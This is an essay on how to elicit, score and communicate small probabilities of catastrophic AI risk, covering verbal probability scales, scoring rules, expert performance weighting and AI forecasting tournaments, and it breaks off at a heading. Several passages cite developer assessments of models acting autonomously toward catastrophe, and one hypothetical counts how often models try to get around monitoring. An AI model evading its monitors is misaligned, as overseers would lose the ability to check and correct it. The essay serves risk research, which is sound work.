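Some small probabilities can be checked against past events. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* puts the chance that an engine failure causes a fatal crash below one in a million flights. Airlines make millions of flights a year, so if the risk were actually one in a million, ten million flights would produce about ten crashes and the error would soon be obvious. Forecasts of catastrophic AI misuse can't be checked this way because there is no comparable record.

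The two headline figures in the institute's 2025 study of AI and biological risk are annual risks of 0.3% and 1.5%. They differ by a factor of five, but the expected number of events in a century is only 0.3 at the lower risk and 1.5 at the higher one. The chance of no event in a century is 0.997¹⁰⁰ ≈ 74% at the lower risk and 0.985¹⁰⁰ ≈ 22% at the higher one, so even 100 years without an event would not establish which figure is right. Ten years without an event would be almost no evidence, since the probability of that is 97% in one case and 86% in the other. After those ten years, someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely to be right should move to only 53% in favour of the lower one.

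The Brier score doesn't solve this problem. If the true risk is 1.5% a year, an expert who reports 1.5% beats one who reports 0.3% by an average of (0.015 − 0.003)² = 0.000144 per year. In any year without an event, the expert who reported 0.3% gets the better score. Chance variation is so large by comparison that the better forecaster's expected lead would take about 1,600 years to reach two standard deviations.

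*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends replacing the Brier score with a *logarithmic score*, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is zero. If a catastrophe occurs, forecasts of 0.1% and one in a million get almost identical Brier scores, 0.998 and 0.999998. Their logarithmic scores are −6.9 and −13.8, and a forecaster who said 0% scores minus infinity, which gives people a good reason not to round down to zero. But the logarithmic score only reduces the wait in the earlier example from about 1,600 years to about 1,000.

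Asking about many rare events at once would be quicker if the events were independent. The events in AI forecasts often aren't, because one widely available model could raise the risk of several disasters together. Karger's alternative is to test formats on rare events whose frequencies are already known, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges. An organiser can score those answers the same day and see which format gets people closest to the right power of ten. Doing well shows that a panellist can use the scale, but not that she knows anything about AI and biological weapons.

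## Verbal scales

An expert who can't choose between 0.1% and 0.01% can write "very unlikely" instead. Developers often describe catastrophic risks this way in their reports. Such words are easy to write and read, but readers attach very different numbers to them, and some don't express a probability.

### Free wording, defined words and risk tiers

With free wording, the writer picks a phrase such as "unlikely" or "a real possibility" and the reader guesses the number. To reduce the guessing, some organisations publish a scale that ties each word to a range. Two well-known scales come from the US intelligence agencies and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. They share four terms:

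| Term | US intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Below 10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Below 33% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Above 66% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Above 90% |

A forecast of 85% is "very likely" to a US analyst but only "likely" to a climate scientist. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* reports that NATO (60–90%) and the European Food Safety Authority (66–90%) would also call it "likely". The IPCC's ranges overlap, so 5% is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". The UK government's probability yardstick has gaps between its ranges. "Unlikely" covers about 25–35% and "realistic possibility" about 40–50%, so there is no term for 37%.

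Unlike a step on one of these scales, a *risk tier* such as "High" or "Critical" often mixes likelihood with severity. Suppose a developer calls a risk "Low" if it expects fewer than 100 deaths a year. A 10% annual chance of an accident that kills 500 people and a 0.001% annual chance of a disaster that kills five million are then both "Low", because the expected number of deaths is 50 a year in each case. The two probabilities differ by a factor of 10,000, so readers can't infer a probability from "Low" without knowing the severity. OpenAI's "High" tier for biology is even less like a probability, because it describes a capability rather than the chance of an attack.

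A tier can also be vague because its definition contains vague words. For example, the European Avalanche Danger Scale uses phrases such as "triggering is likely". In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study in Scotland, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, including one who took it to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. These forecasters may have felt that even 10% is a high chance for an avalanche. Similarly, Stelling and colleagues found that AI developers' thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached.

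### What readers take a word to mean

In 1961 President Kennedy asked the US Joint Chiefs of Staff whether a plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs was feasible. The chiefs put the chance of success at about 30% (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019, *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*), but they wrote that the plan had "a fair chance". Kennedy reportedly took this as encouragement, and the invasion failed.

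Experiments show that people often misunderstand each other's probability phrases. *A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995) describes an experiment in which 20 people used 111 different phrases for 11 probabilities. Readers also tend to interpret phrases as closer to 50% than the writers intended.

The same person may read a word differently depending on the subject. The US National Weather Service allowed its forecasters to use "chance" only for a 30%, 40% or 50% probability of rain. When weather forecasters read the word in medical examples, they took it to mean 39% on average for a twisted ankle being sprained rather than broken, but 18% for a flu shot having life-threatening effects. People seem to adjust a word's meaning to how common they think the event is. If a report calls both a delayed product launch and an AI-assisted pandemic "unlikely",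 readers will probably infer two different probabilities, even if they know the report's official scale.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes the largest test of a defined scale, which involved almost 11,000 people in 24 countries. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability that the authors had in mind. Some could consult the IPCC's table of definitions, while others saw the range beside the word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". In every country, people read the words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

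Printing the range beside the word raised the share of estimates that fell inside it from 27% to 40%. It also brought the estimates of readers of different languages closer together. The other 60% still fell outside the range, perhaps because some people gave their own view of the climate instead of the authors' view and because the overlapping ranges confused others. The separate table helped little because people opened it only about one time in eight.

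In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) ran a similar experiment with 924 people, using sentences from US intelligence reports and the US scale, whose ranges don't overlap. They measured how closely each reader's range matched the official one. If a reader thinks "very unlikely" means 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover between them, a match of 53%. The average match was 32% with no definitions and 66% with the range in brackets after the term. Putting the definitions behind a link or in a pop-up helped much less.

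The 66% can't be compared with the 40% in the climate study, because the first measures overlap between ranges and the second counts single estimates. But both studies support printing the number every time a developer uses a term such as "very low". A developer that defines the term in an appendix should expect most readers to miss the definition.

Another approach is to fit the ranges to ordinary usage. Budescu and his colleagues derived new ranges from what Americans said the four words meant to them. Budescu reports that about 40% of estimates by Australian and British readers fell inside these ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. This approach wouldn't work well for catastrophic risks, because people use "very unlikely" for a broader range than the IPCC does, and a report on AI and pandemics needs terms that separate 1% from 0.01%.

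### Accuracy lost by rounding to words

Even if every reader knew the exact range for each word, a scale with few words would lose information. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2015) measured this loss in *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting*, an earlier draft of their study of rounding. They took 764,448 numerical forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a team in a US government forecasting tournament, replaced each with the midpoint of its category, and recalculated the Brier score. On the US scale, a forecast of 58% would become 67.5%, the midpoint of "likely" (55% to 80%).

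They tested two versions of the seven-word US scale, one with seven equal ranges and the 2015 version, which has narrower ranges near 0% and 100%. They also tested three categories, to represent "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence, and two, to represent phrases such as "we judge that", which imply only that something is more likely than not. The table gives the median increase in error across the tournament's questions:

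| Categories | Untrained individuals | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven, 2015 ranges | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.9% |
| Seven, equal ranges | 0.2% | 1.5% | 9.9% |
| Three | 3.5% | 6.5% | 51.8% |
| Two | 12.2% | 20.1% | 136.1% |

Most people lose almost no accuracy when they forecast with a well-designed scale of seven words. The best forecasters lose much more when the categories are crude, partly because their errors are so small. Suppose a superforecaster gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen, for a Brier score of 0.0004. With seven equal ranges, her forecast becomes about 7% and her score 0.005, which is 13 times worse. With two, her forecast becomes 25% and her score 0.0625, which is 156 times worse.

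A few such questions can dominate an average. The 2015 draft reports a mean loss of 37.7% for superforecasters with seven equal ranges, but Mellers and colleagues later reported 10.4% for the same kind of rounding. The medians hardly differ (9.9% and 10.2%), so they are safer to rely on.

The people who lost the most accuracy from rounding were more skilled, had answered more questions and had revised their forecasts more often. An hour of randomly assigned training in probability also increased the number of categories that people could use effectively. Education and skill with numbers made little difference once the researchers took these factors into account. A biologist with no mathematical background might therefore learn to make fine distinctions fairly quickly.

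People in the tournament made their forecasts an average of 72 days before the outcome was known, which limits what the tournament implies for dangerous AI capabilities. For forecasts made at least 83 days ahead, superforecasters' median loss with seven equal ranges was 5.6% instead of 9.9%. The loss may be smaller still for forecasts made several years ahead.

For very rare events, the loss is probably greater than the table suggests. The lowest category on the 2015 US scale covers everything below 5%, so forecasts of 4% and 0.004% get the same label. The difference between them barely affects the Brier score, but it would matter to a government deciding how much to spend on preventing a pandemic.

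### Why people can judge well in words

An experiment by Wallsten, Budescu and Zwick (1993) seems to contradict these results. Participants judged whether statements about geography, population and history were true, giving their confidence in numbers in one session and in words in another. Their accuracy scores were nearly identical. They were somewhat more overconfident when using words, but they chose the middle of the scale more often when using numbers, perhaps because 50% is a convenient answer for someone with only a vague opinion.

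The participants chose their own phrases and then rated how well various probabilities fit each one, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Suppose a participant rates the fit of "probable" as 0.5 for 60% and 1 for both 70% and 80%. An analyst can average these probabilities, weighted by fit, and record her "probable" as (0.5 × 60 + 70 + 80) ÷ 2.5 = 72%.

The experiment tested whether people judge worse when they think in words. It removed the main problem with communicating in words, because the analyst had a personal dictionary for each participant. Friedman and colleagues tested what happens when an analyst rounds a finer judgment to one of a few fixed categories. People may reason as well in words as in numbers, but information can still be lost when someone else reads or rounds their words.

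The two studies' results are also more consistent than they seem. The untrained individuals in the tournament lost less than 1% of their accuracy with seven categories, so ordinary participants with a rich vocabulary of their own should do about as well in words as in numbers. Verbal forecasts should lose more accuracy on a panel that includes superforecasters, or in a published report whose readers have no dictionary for the terms.

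Wallsten and Budescu also review experiments in which people bet on the basis of verbal or numerical probabilities. The format made little difference to average results. In one experiment, people won 1.2% more and lost 4.7% less with numbers than with words. The exception was a task with four possible outcomes instead of two, in which people estimated probabilities less accurately from words than from numbers. This is a reason not to describe a whole set of probability bins in words.

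### The argument that numbers give false precision

The US National Intelligence Council once explained that exact numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". The full argument goes roughly like this:

1. Experts have only vague beliefs about events without precedent.
2. A forecast should be no more precise than the belief behind it.
3. A number is more precise than a vague belief.
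4. A word is about as vague as the belief, so experts should use words.

Such beliefs are usually vague, as the unstable answers in earlier experiments suggest, but they still contain information. Rounding away the differences between 20%, 25% and 30% made the tournament's forecasts less accurate, which would not have happened if those differences were only noise. Many of the tournament's questions were also about one-off events, such as whether a particular leader would lose power.

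Readers can also reasonably ask that a forecast not overstate what the expert knows, and there is some evidence that precision influences them. Wallsten and Budescu describe experiments in which people ranking gambles paid more attention to the probabilities when these were numbers and more to the prizes when the probabilities were words. A reader may therefore give "12%" more weight than the evidence behind it justifies.

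An expert who uses numbers can give a range, such as "between 5% and 40%", which shows the reader both roughly where her belief lies and how imprecise it is. The word "unlikely" doesn't reliably convey either. An expert who is confident in 30% and one who would accept anything from 5% to 45% can both use it, and the reader can't tell them apart. Wallsten and Budescu note that words can convey nuances that an interval can't, but an expert can add those in a written rationale.

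Words can also hide disagreement. In 2011 the CIA told President Obama there was a "strong possibility" that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. When Obama pressed for numbers, the agency's deputy director said 60% and another official said 95%. The deputy director explained that he was more cautious because of the agency's mistakes over Iraq's weapons. Asking for numbers exposed a disagreement, and the reasons for it, that the phrase had concealed, although Obama wondered whether the percentages disguised uncertainty.

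The argument therefore works against a single, unexplained number. It doesn't show that a word is better than an interval.

### When words are good enough

Some experts, like the medical specialists who spaced their marks on a numerical line to look pleasing, find it very hard to reason in probabilities. If an organiser insists on a percentage, such an expert may give one that means nothing to her. It is better to let her say "a decent chance" and then find out what she means. The organiser can show her a probability wheel with 20%, then 40%, then 60% coloured in and ask which fits best. This is a simple version of the personal dictionary in Wallsten and colleagues' experiment, and it gives the analyst a number without asking the expert to invent one.

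Words are also adequate when a decision has only two or three options. Suppose a developer will strengthen its safeguards if the chance of crossing a capability threshold within a year is at least 10%. Forecasts of 15% and 60% lead to the same action, so the developer needs only two categories, which it can call "unlikely enough to wait" (below 10%) and "too likely to wait" (10% or more).

A boundary between two terms on the scale has to fall at the developer's cut-off. "Very unlikely" on the US scale covers 5–20%, so an expert who uses it leaves this developer unsure whether the probability is above its cut-off. If the developer later lowers its cut-off to 5%, it could reuse numerical forecasts but would have to ask the panel again for verbal ones.

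### How risk reports worded catastrophe in 2026

Two statements by Anthropic show how developers currently describe their most serious risks. Its sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 concludes that there is a "very low but not negligible" risk of the model acting autonomously in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic judged the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, to be "very low, but higher than for previous models".

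The comparison in the second statement indicates that risk has gone up, but not by how much. If the risk from Opus 4.6 was 0.01%, a risk of 0.011% from Mythos Preview would fit the wording, and 0.5% might too. Neither statement specifies a time period, so readers can't tell whether "very low" applies to a month, a year or the whole time the model is in use.

Small changes on a verbal scale are hard to interpret. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) at first described alignment risk, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions, as "low" in the summary and "very low" in the main text. It corrected the summary to "very low" on June 25. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from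 "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Readers couldn't tell whether the estimated risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold.

The August rating also seems to combine likelihood with confidence. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the individual claims in Anthropic's report pointed to "very low", but the company chose "low" out of caution because it had become less certain. An interval would have separated the two. Widening it from 0.05–0.2% to 0.05–2% would show that the company had become less sure, while moving it to 1–2% would show that the company thought the danger had grown.

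The individual claims are no easier to check. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that there is severe misalignment across a wide range of situations that it has failed to notice, and "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm if there is. Under the US ranges for "very unlikely" (5–20%) and "likely" (55–80%), the chance that the problem exists and the safeguards fail is between 0.05 × 0.20 = 1% and 0.20 × 0.45 = 9%. Not every such failure would end in catastrophe, but few people would call 9% "very low". Anthropic presumably means something much smaller by "very unlikely", but readers can't know how much smaller.

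Outside reviewers face the same difficulty. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's February argument that catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low and concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim. METR could assess the reasoning without a number. But if one side means 0.1% by "very low" and the other means 2%, their disagreement may be mostly about what the phrase means.

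A reader can't test "very low", or any other very small probability, by waiting to see what happens, but can test forecasts of more common warning signs. For example, a developer could predict that its models will try to get around monitoring in fewer than 1 in 100,000 internal sessions over the next six months. If it runs ten million sessions in that time, it should find fewer than 100 attempts. An outside auditor who finds 400 will know the forecast was wrong.

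## Weighting experts by calibration

An organiser can also use questions with checkable answers to decide how much influence each expert should have. The best-known method is the *classical model*, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology in the late 1980s. Analysts have since used it on subjects such as nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions and rising sea levels. Each expert answers the questions the organiser cares about, along with *seed questions* from her own field. The analyst knows the answers to the seed questions, or soon will, but the expert does not. Her scores on the seed questions determine how much her other answers count. This is called *performance weighting*.

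### From quantiles to weights

Cooke, in *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, gives the full calculation. The expert states her 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for every question. These divide the possible values into four ranges, to which she has in effect given probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The analyst counts how many of the N true values fall in each range and divides by N to get four shares, s₁ to s₄. He then measures how far these shares are from the ones her answers imply:

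D = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂/0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃/0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄/0.05)]

An empty range adds nothing to the sum. D is zero if the shares match exactly, and it grows as they diverge.

Even a perfectly calibrated expert will show some mismatch by chance. Her calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least as large as hers:

C = P(χ²₃ ≥ D)

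χ²₃ is the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which approximates how D varies by chance. C is a p-value. Statisticians normally use a low p-value, often below 0.05, to reject a hypothesis, but Cooke uses it to grade the expert. A score near zero means her stated probabilities are very unlikely to be right.

The analyst also scores informativeness, for which he needs a complete distribution. He spreads the expert's probability evenly within each of her four ranges, because, as TU Delft's *How to construct experts' distributions* explains, this adds the least information to what she said. The outer ranges need end points, so he takes the lowest and highest values among all the experts' quantiles and the true answer, and usually extends that span by 10% at each end. If her four ranges take up shares r₁ to r₄ of the span, her informativeness on that question is:

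I = 0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)

This is zero if she spreads her probability evenly over the whole span, and it rises as her interval narrows. The analyst averages it over the seeds and calculates her weight:

w = C × I if C is at least α, and w = 0 otherwise

The combined forecast is the average of the experts' distributions, weighted by w. To choose the cutoff α, the analyst tries different values and keeps the one whose combined forecast has the highest C × I on the seeds. With a cutoff, the weight is a proper score in the long run, so an expert who answers enough seeds can expect to get the most weight by stating the quantiles she believes.

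In a common variant, each expert's weight on a question varies with how informative her answer is. An expert who knows little about one subject can then give a wide interval and lose influence only on that question.

### Two experts and ten seeds

Suppose two experts on a panel answer ten seeds. One seed asks what share of novices completed a laboratory task in an unpublished trial. The first expert's quantiles are 20%, 30% and 50%, and the second's are 25%, 30% and 40%. The panel's lowest and highest figures are 10% and 60%, so the extended span runs from 5% to 65%. For simplicity, assume that both experts are equally informative on the other nine seeds.

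| | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
| True values in each range | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 4, 2, 1, 3 |
| Mismatch D | 0.89 | 21.1 |
| Calibration score C | 0.83 | 0.0001 |
| Informativeness I | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| C × I | 0.35 | 0.0001 |
| Share of the weight without a cutoff | 99.97% | 0.03% |

The second expert's 90% intervals contained only three of the ten true values. Her intervals are half as wide as the first expert's, which makes her 2.4 times as informative, but her calibration score is more than 8,000 times lower. Any calibration cutoff above 0.0001 would reduce her weight to zero. Cooke designed the model so that informativeness matters mainly between experts who are about equally well calibrated.

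The first expert's score of 0.83 is the highest possible with ten seeds, even though the expert's intervals contained eight true values rather than nine. A perfect match is impossible because it would require half a true value in each outer range.

### Experts who are closer together

The same arithmetic makes small differences between experts look large. If one true value had fallen just below the first expert's 5% quantile instead of just above it, her counts would have been 2, 3, 4 and 1. Her calibration score would have dropped from 0.83 to 0.31, and she would have lost more than half her unnormalised weight. Counts of 2, 3, 3 and 2, meaning that only six of ten values fell inside her 90% intervals, still give a score of 0.10.

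In *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, Cooke (2013) simulated how often such scores mislead. He compared a perfectly calibrated expert with a severely overconfident one, whose 90% intervals contain the truth 60% of the time. The overconfident expert got the higher score 24% of the time with five seeds and 14% of the time with ten. With ten seeds, the overconfident expert had a 46% chance of scoring at least 0.05. Milder overconfidence is harder to detect. With five seeds, an expert whose 90% intervals contain the truth 80% of the time scored 0.41 on average, compared with 0.50 for a perfectly calibrated expert. Chance moved either score by about 0.24 in a typical run.

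The weights can be unstable even with many seeds. In a study of how radioactive material spreads through the air, Cooke removed each of the 23 seeds in turn and recalculated the weights. One expert's share of the total weight ranged from 41% to 100%, depending on which seed was missing.

But real experts often differ by much more than this. Of 530 experts in 49 panels, only 140 had calibration scores that would pass the usual 5% test. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that the best calibration score in a panel was typically 890,000 times the worst. Ten seeds are enough to identify experts like the second one in the table, but not enough to rank the others.

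### Tests against equal weights

In 32 of the 33 panels that Colson and Cooke studied, performance weights did better than equal weights on the seed questions used to set them. This is weak evidence that they would do better on other questions, because the analyst had chosen the weights to do well on those seeds. The questions of real interest seldom resolve in time for a better test, so researchers set the weights with some of the seeds and score the combined forecast on the rest.

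*Comment on Cooke's classical method* (Clemen, 2008) raised this problem and tested 14 panels by holding back one seed at a time. Performance weights beat equal weights in nine of them. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would win in at least nine of 14 panels about 21% of the time. Clemen compared equal weighting to an index fund, which expert stock pickers rarely beat.

Cooke's main reply was that holding back one seed at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert says that a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, another says 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The experts deserve equal weight, which gives a combined forecast of 50%. If the analyst holds back one tail, the first expert's forecast fits the remaining nine tosses four times as well as the second's, so the first expert gets 80% of the weight. The combined forecast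 then gives the held-back tail only a 32% chance. The same happens with every toss, because removing a seed always shifts weight toward the experts who forecast it badly.

The bias is real, but the example uses two experts whose errors are exact opposites, so it doesn't show how much the bias affected Clemen's result. A test that holds back more seeds is more informative. In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) took 13 panels with at least 16 seeds each, set the weights using half of each panel's seeds, tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons.

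Colson and Cooke used 33 newer panels, from 2006 to 2015. For each panel, they set the weights on 80% of the seeds, tested them on the other 20%, and averaged the results over every possible split (45 splits for a panel with ten seeds). Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 panels, and their combined score, calibration times informativeness, was typically 1.44 times as high. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) added 16 panels in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*. Performance weights now did better in 42 of 49, with a typical ratio of 1.63. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would occur less than once in five million trials.

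The benefit of performance weights varies widely between panels. In Colson and Cooke's test, performance weights scored 7.5 times as high as equal weights in a panel on errors by flight crews, but less than half as high in one on surgical procedures. Performance weights help most when a panel has at least one very well-calibrated expert. Where the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, Cooke and colleagues found that performance weights typically scored 2.1 times as high as equal weights, compared with 1.2 times in the other panels.

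### Narrower forecasts or better ones

Performance weights beat equal weights mainly by producing narrower forecasts. In Colson and Cooke's test, the performance-weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but they were less well calibrated, with an average calibration score on held-out seed questions of 0.43 across the 49 panels, compared with 0.54 for equal weights.

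Cooke and colleagues describe this loss as modest. But with only two held-out seeds, the test is so weak that a small drop in the score can correspond to a large drop in the hit rate. If every test used two seeds and the true values fell evenly on either side of the median, an average score of 0.54 would mean that the 90% intervals contained the true value about 88% of the time. A score of 0.43 would mean about 74%. These figures are only a rough guide because the test sets varied in size, but the difference still matters to a developer that plans its safeguards around the early end of the interval.

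Performance weights also improve the median forecast, though not by much. In the 49 panels, averaging the experts' medians produced errors typically 1.65 times as large as those from performance weights, and 1.46 times as large as those from combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights. Combining full distributions with equal weights therefore produced errors only about 13% larger than performance weights did (1.65/1.46), and this comparison favours performance weights because it uses the same seeds that set them. Most of the improvement over averaging medians came from asking experts for quantiles and combining their full distributions.

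### Skill or luck

Experts' scores might differ only because some had a bad day or happened to know the answers to more of the seed questions, which would be an argument for equal weights. Marti, Mazzuchi and Cooke (2021) tested this idea on 44 panels in *Are Performance Weights Beneficial*. They created imaginary experts 1,000 times for each panel, each time shuffling the real experts' answers to each seed question so that every imaginary expert had a random mixture of the panel's answers.

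In 16 of the 44 panels, the real experts' average calibration score was higher than in more than 95% of the shuffled panels. Luck alone would produce about two such cases. Shuffling lowers the average because it breaks up the consistently good sets of answers that earn high scores. The best experts in the real panels also tended to score higher than the best in the shuffled panels, and the worst tended to score lower. In their later test of 49 panels, Cooke and colleagues estimated that luck might explain the differences between experts in about a fifth of them.

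Even when one expert is better than another, equal weights can produce the better forecast, because ten seed questions may measure the difference too poorly. Marti and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that rejecting the luck hypothesis also means rejecting equal weights. The shuffling test shows that experts differ in skill, but only tests on held-out questions can show whether the weights capture those differences.

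### What the critics still have on their side

Clemen's objection is much weaker now that later tests have used more panels and held back more seeds. But they all test seeds against other seeds, so they can't detect whether an expert who is well calibrated about published trials is badly calibrated about models that don't exist yet. Cooke also co-wrote all the favourable tests described above. He and his colleagues have published the data, and one test by other researchers, Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani, also found an advantage for performance weights in 45 of 62 panels. Another outside group, Lin and Cheng, found a significant advantage in 28 panels but none when they expanded the test to 40, although they too held back one seed at a time.

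Some critics object to Cooke's calibration score because it counts only which range a true value falls in, so an expert who misses narrowly gets the same score as one who misses by a factor of ten. Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*, compared it with four measures that use the exact position of each true value. Of the 530 experts, only 27% passed the 5% threshold on Cooke's score, while 62% did on the most lenient measure.

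This choice affected the overall comparison less. On four of the five measures, including Cooke's, performance weights produced better-calibrated forecasts than equal weights. Equal weights did slightly better on the fifth, but that measure gives better scores to experts whose intervals are too wide and does not penalise those who consistently guess too high or too low.

An organiser who uses performance weights should therefore also report the equally weighted forecast, and recalculate the weights with each seed question removed. In a 2018 panel on melting ice sheets, with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from every possible group of 13 seed questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100%. When weights are this unstable, it is safer to exclude only the experts with extremely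 low calibration scores and weight the rest equally.

### The Sheffield approach

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, developed by the statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, does not weight experts. The experts first read the same summary of the evidence. Each then gives private judgments, for example as quantiles or by placing chips in the roulette method. A facilitator shows everyone the results and leads a discussion of why they differ. Finally, the group agrees on a single distribution, which should represent what a *rational impartial observer* would believe after hearing all the judgments and the reasons for them, even if the experts themselves still disagree.

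Group discussion suits a panel where one member knows something decisive. Suppose four experts expect a model to fail at a task, and the fifth has seen an unpublished test in which it succeeded. Equal weights would give her a fifth of the influence, and performance weights would depend on how well she answered unrelated seed questions. In a discussion, she can describe the test, and the others can change their minds. Discussion also requires no seed questions, which is a considerable advantage in a field where few questions have been resolved.

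But a senior or persuasive expert can pull the group towards her own view, and the procedure doesn't test whether the agreed distribution is well calibrated. A single distribution can also hide a disagreement that a government would want to know about, so the organiser should publish the private judgments too. The IDEA protocol that Murray and colleagues used for their ransomware panel is a compromise in which experts discuss the question but give separate final answers, which an analyst can still weight.

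The two approaches can also be combined. A Sheffield group could agree on distributions for ten seed questions, and the analyst could score them as if they came from one expert. A poor score would be evidence that the group's discussion had led to agreement but not to good calibration.

### Formats that allow this weighting

The classical model can be used only if experts give quantiles for quantities that have a true value, because the analyst has to know which of an expert's ranges contains each true value. Answers such as "unlikely", "30%" or a single best guess don't provide those ranges. Averaging best guesses can also be unreliable. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, reports that a few of experts' best guesses are so wildly wrong that averaging the guesses may never produce a stable result.

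The analyst can estimate quantiles from probability bins, but the four-step question is harder to score because he has to rescale each interval to 90% confidence. For the expert who gave 20% to 50% with 60% confidence and a best guess of 30%, the upper bound becomes 60% with the linear method but about 69% with a bell curve. A true value of 65% would therefore be a miss with the linear method but a hit with the bell curve. One such change reduced the first expert's calibration score from 0.83 to 0.31.

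An organiser who might want performance weights should therefore ask for the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles from the start, because she can't recover them later from answers given only in words or as single probabilities.

### Weighting single probabilities

For probabilities of yes-or-no events, the analyst can base the weights on Brier scores from resolved questions. One simple rule weights each expert in proportion to how far her average score is below 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. An expert who averages 0.15 then has twice the weight of one who averages 0.20. The experts must have answered the same questions, since otherwise the rule favors those who got the easy ones.

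A stricter option is to keep only the best forecasters, as the Good Judgment Project did when it selected its superforecasters. Colson and Cooke point out that this amounted to giving 98% of the participants no weight.

Brier scores also need many questions to rank experts reliably. Suppose ten independent events each have a 70% chance of happening. One expert forecasts 70% for each, and another forecasts 90%. The second expert still gets the better average score 15% of the time, and the two tie 23% of the time.

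Cooke's deeper objection is that Brier scores can favour a badly calibrated expert. In his example, two forecasters give the chance of rain on each of 1,000 days. Both say 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%, using each probability on 100 days. The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated. For the second, it never rains when she says less than 50% and always rains when she says more. Her probabilities are badly wrong, yet her average Brier score is better, at 0.08 against the first forecaster's 0.17.

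Whether this is a flaw depends on how the organiser will use the forecasts. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella should prefer the second forecaster, who is always on the right side of 50%. She would mislead an analyst who multiplies probabilities together to estimate a risk, because events she puts at 45% never happen. The analyst can check each expert's calibration separately, but this takes many forecasts. If an expert says 10% on 20 questions and the true rate is 20%, there is a 21% chance that two or fewer of the events happen and her forecasts look fine.

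The organiser could instead ask for quantiles on the seed questions and apply the resulting weights to the experts' probabilities for the event she cares about. This assumes that experts who give good intervals also give good probabilities, which format dependence makes doubtful. An expert could lose her influence on the main question because her intervals are too narrow, even though answering that question doesn't require intervals.

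## What resolved forecasts about AI show

Performance weighting depends on seed questions, and for years there were few good ones about AI. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts on 111 questions about AI progress, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away. By June 2023, 69 of them had a clear answer, according to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023).

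Researchers have now scored more forecasts about AI, including forecasts of benchmark results, company revenue and the outcome of a large laboratory trial. But the forecasters who did best on the trial belong to a group that did badly on benchmarks, so it is hard to know whose views on dangerous capabilities deserve more weight.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The most relevant case so far comes from a trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work alone on tasks that model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use leading AI models, with safety filters switched off, as well as the internet. The other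 76 had only the internet.

The main outcome was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) succeeded, a difference that chance could easily explain.

AI seemed to help with parts of the work. In the group with AI, 69% completed the cell task, compared with 55% in the other group, and a larger share reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

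### What 77 forecasters expected

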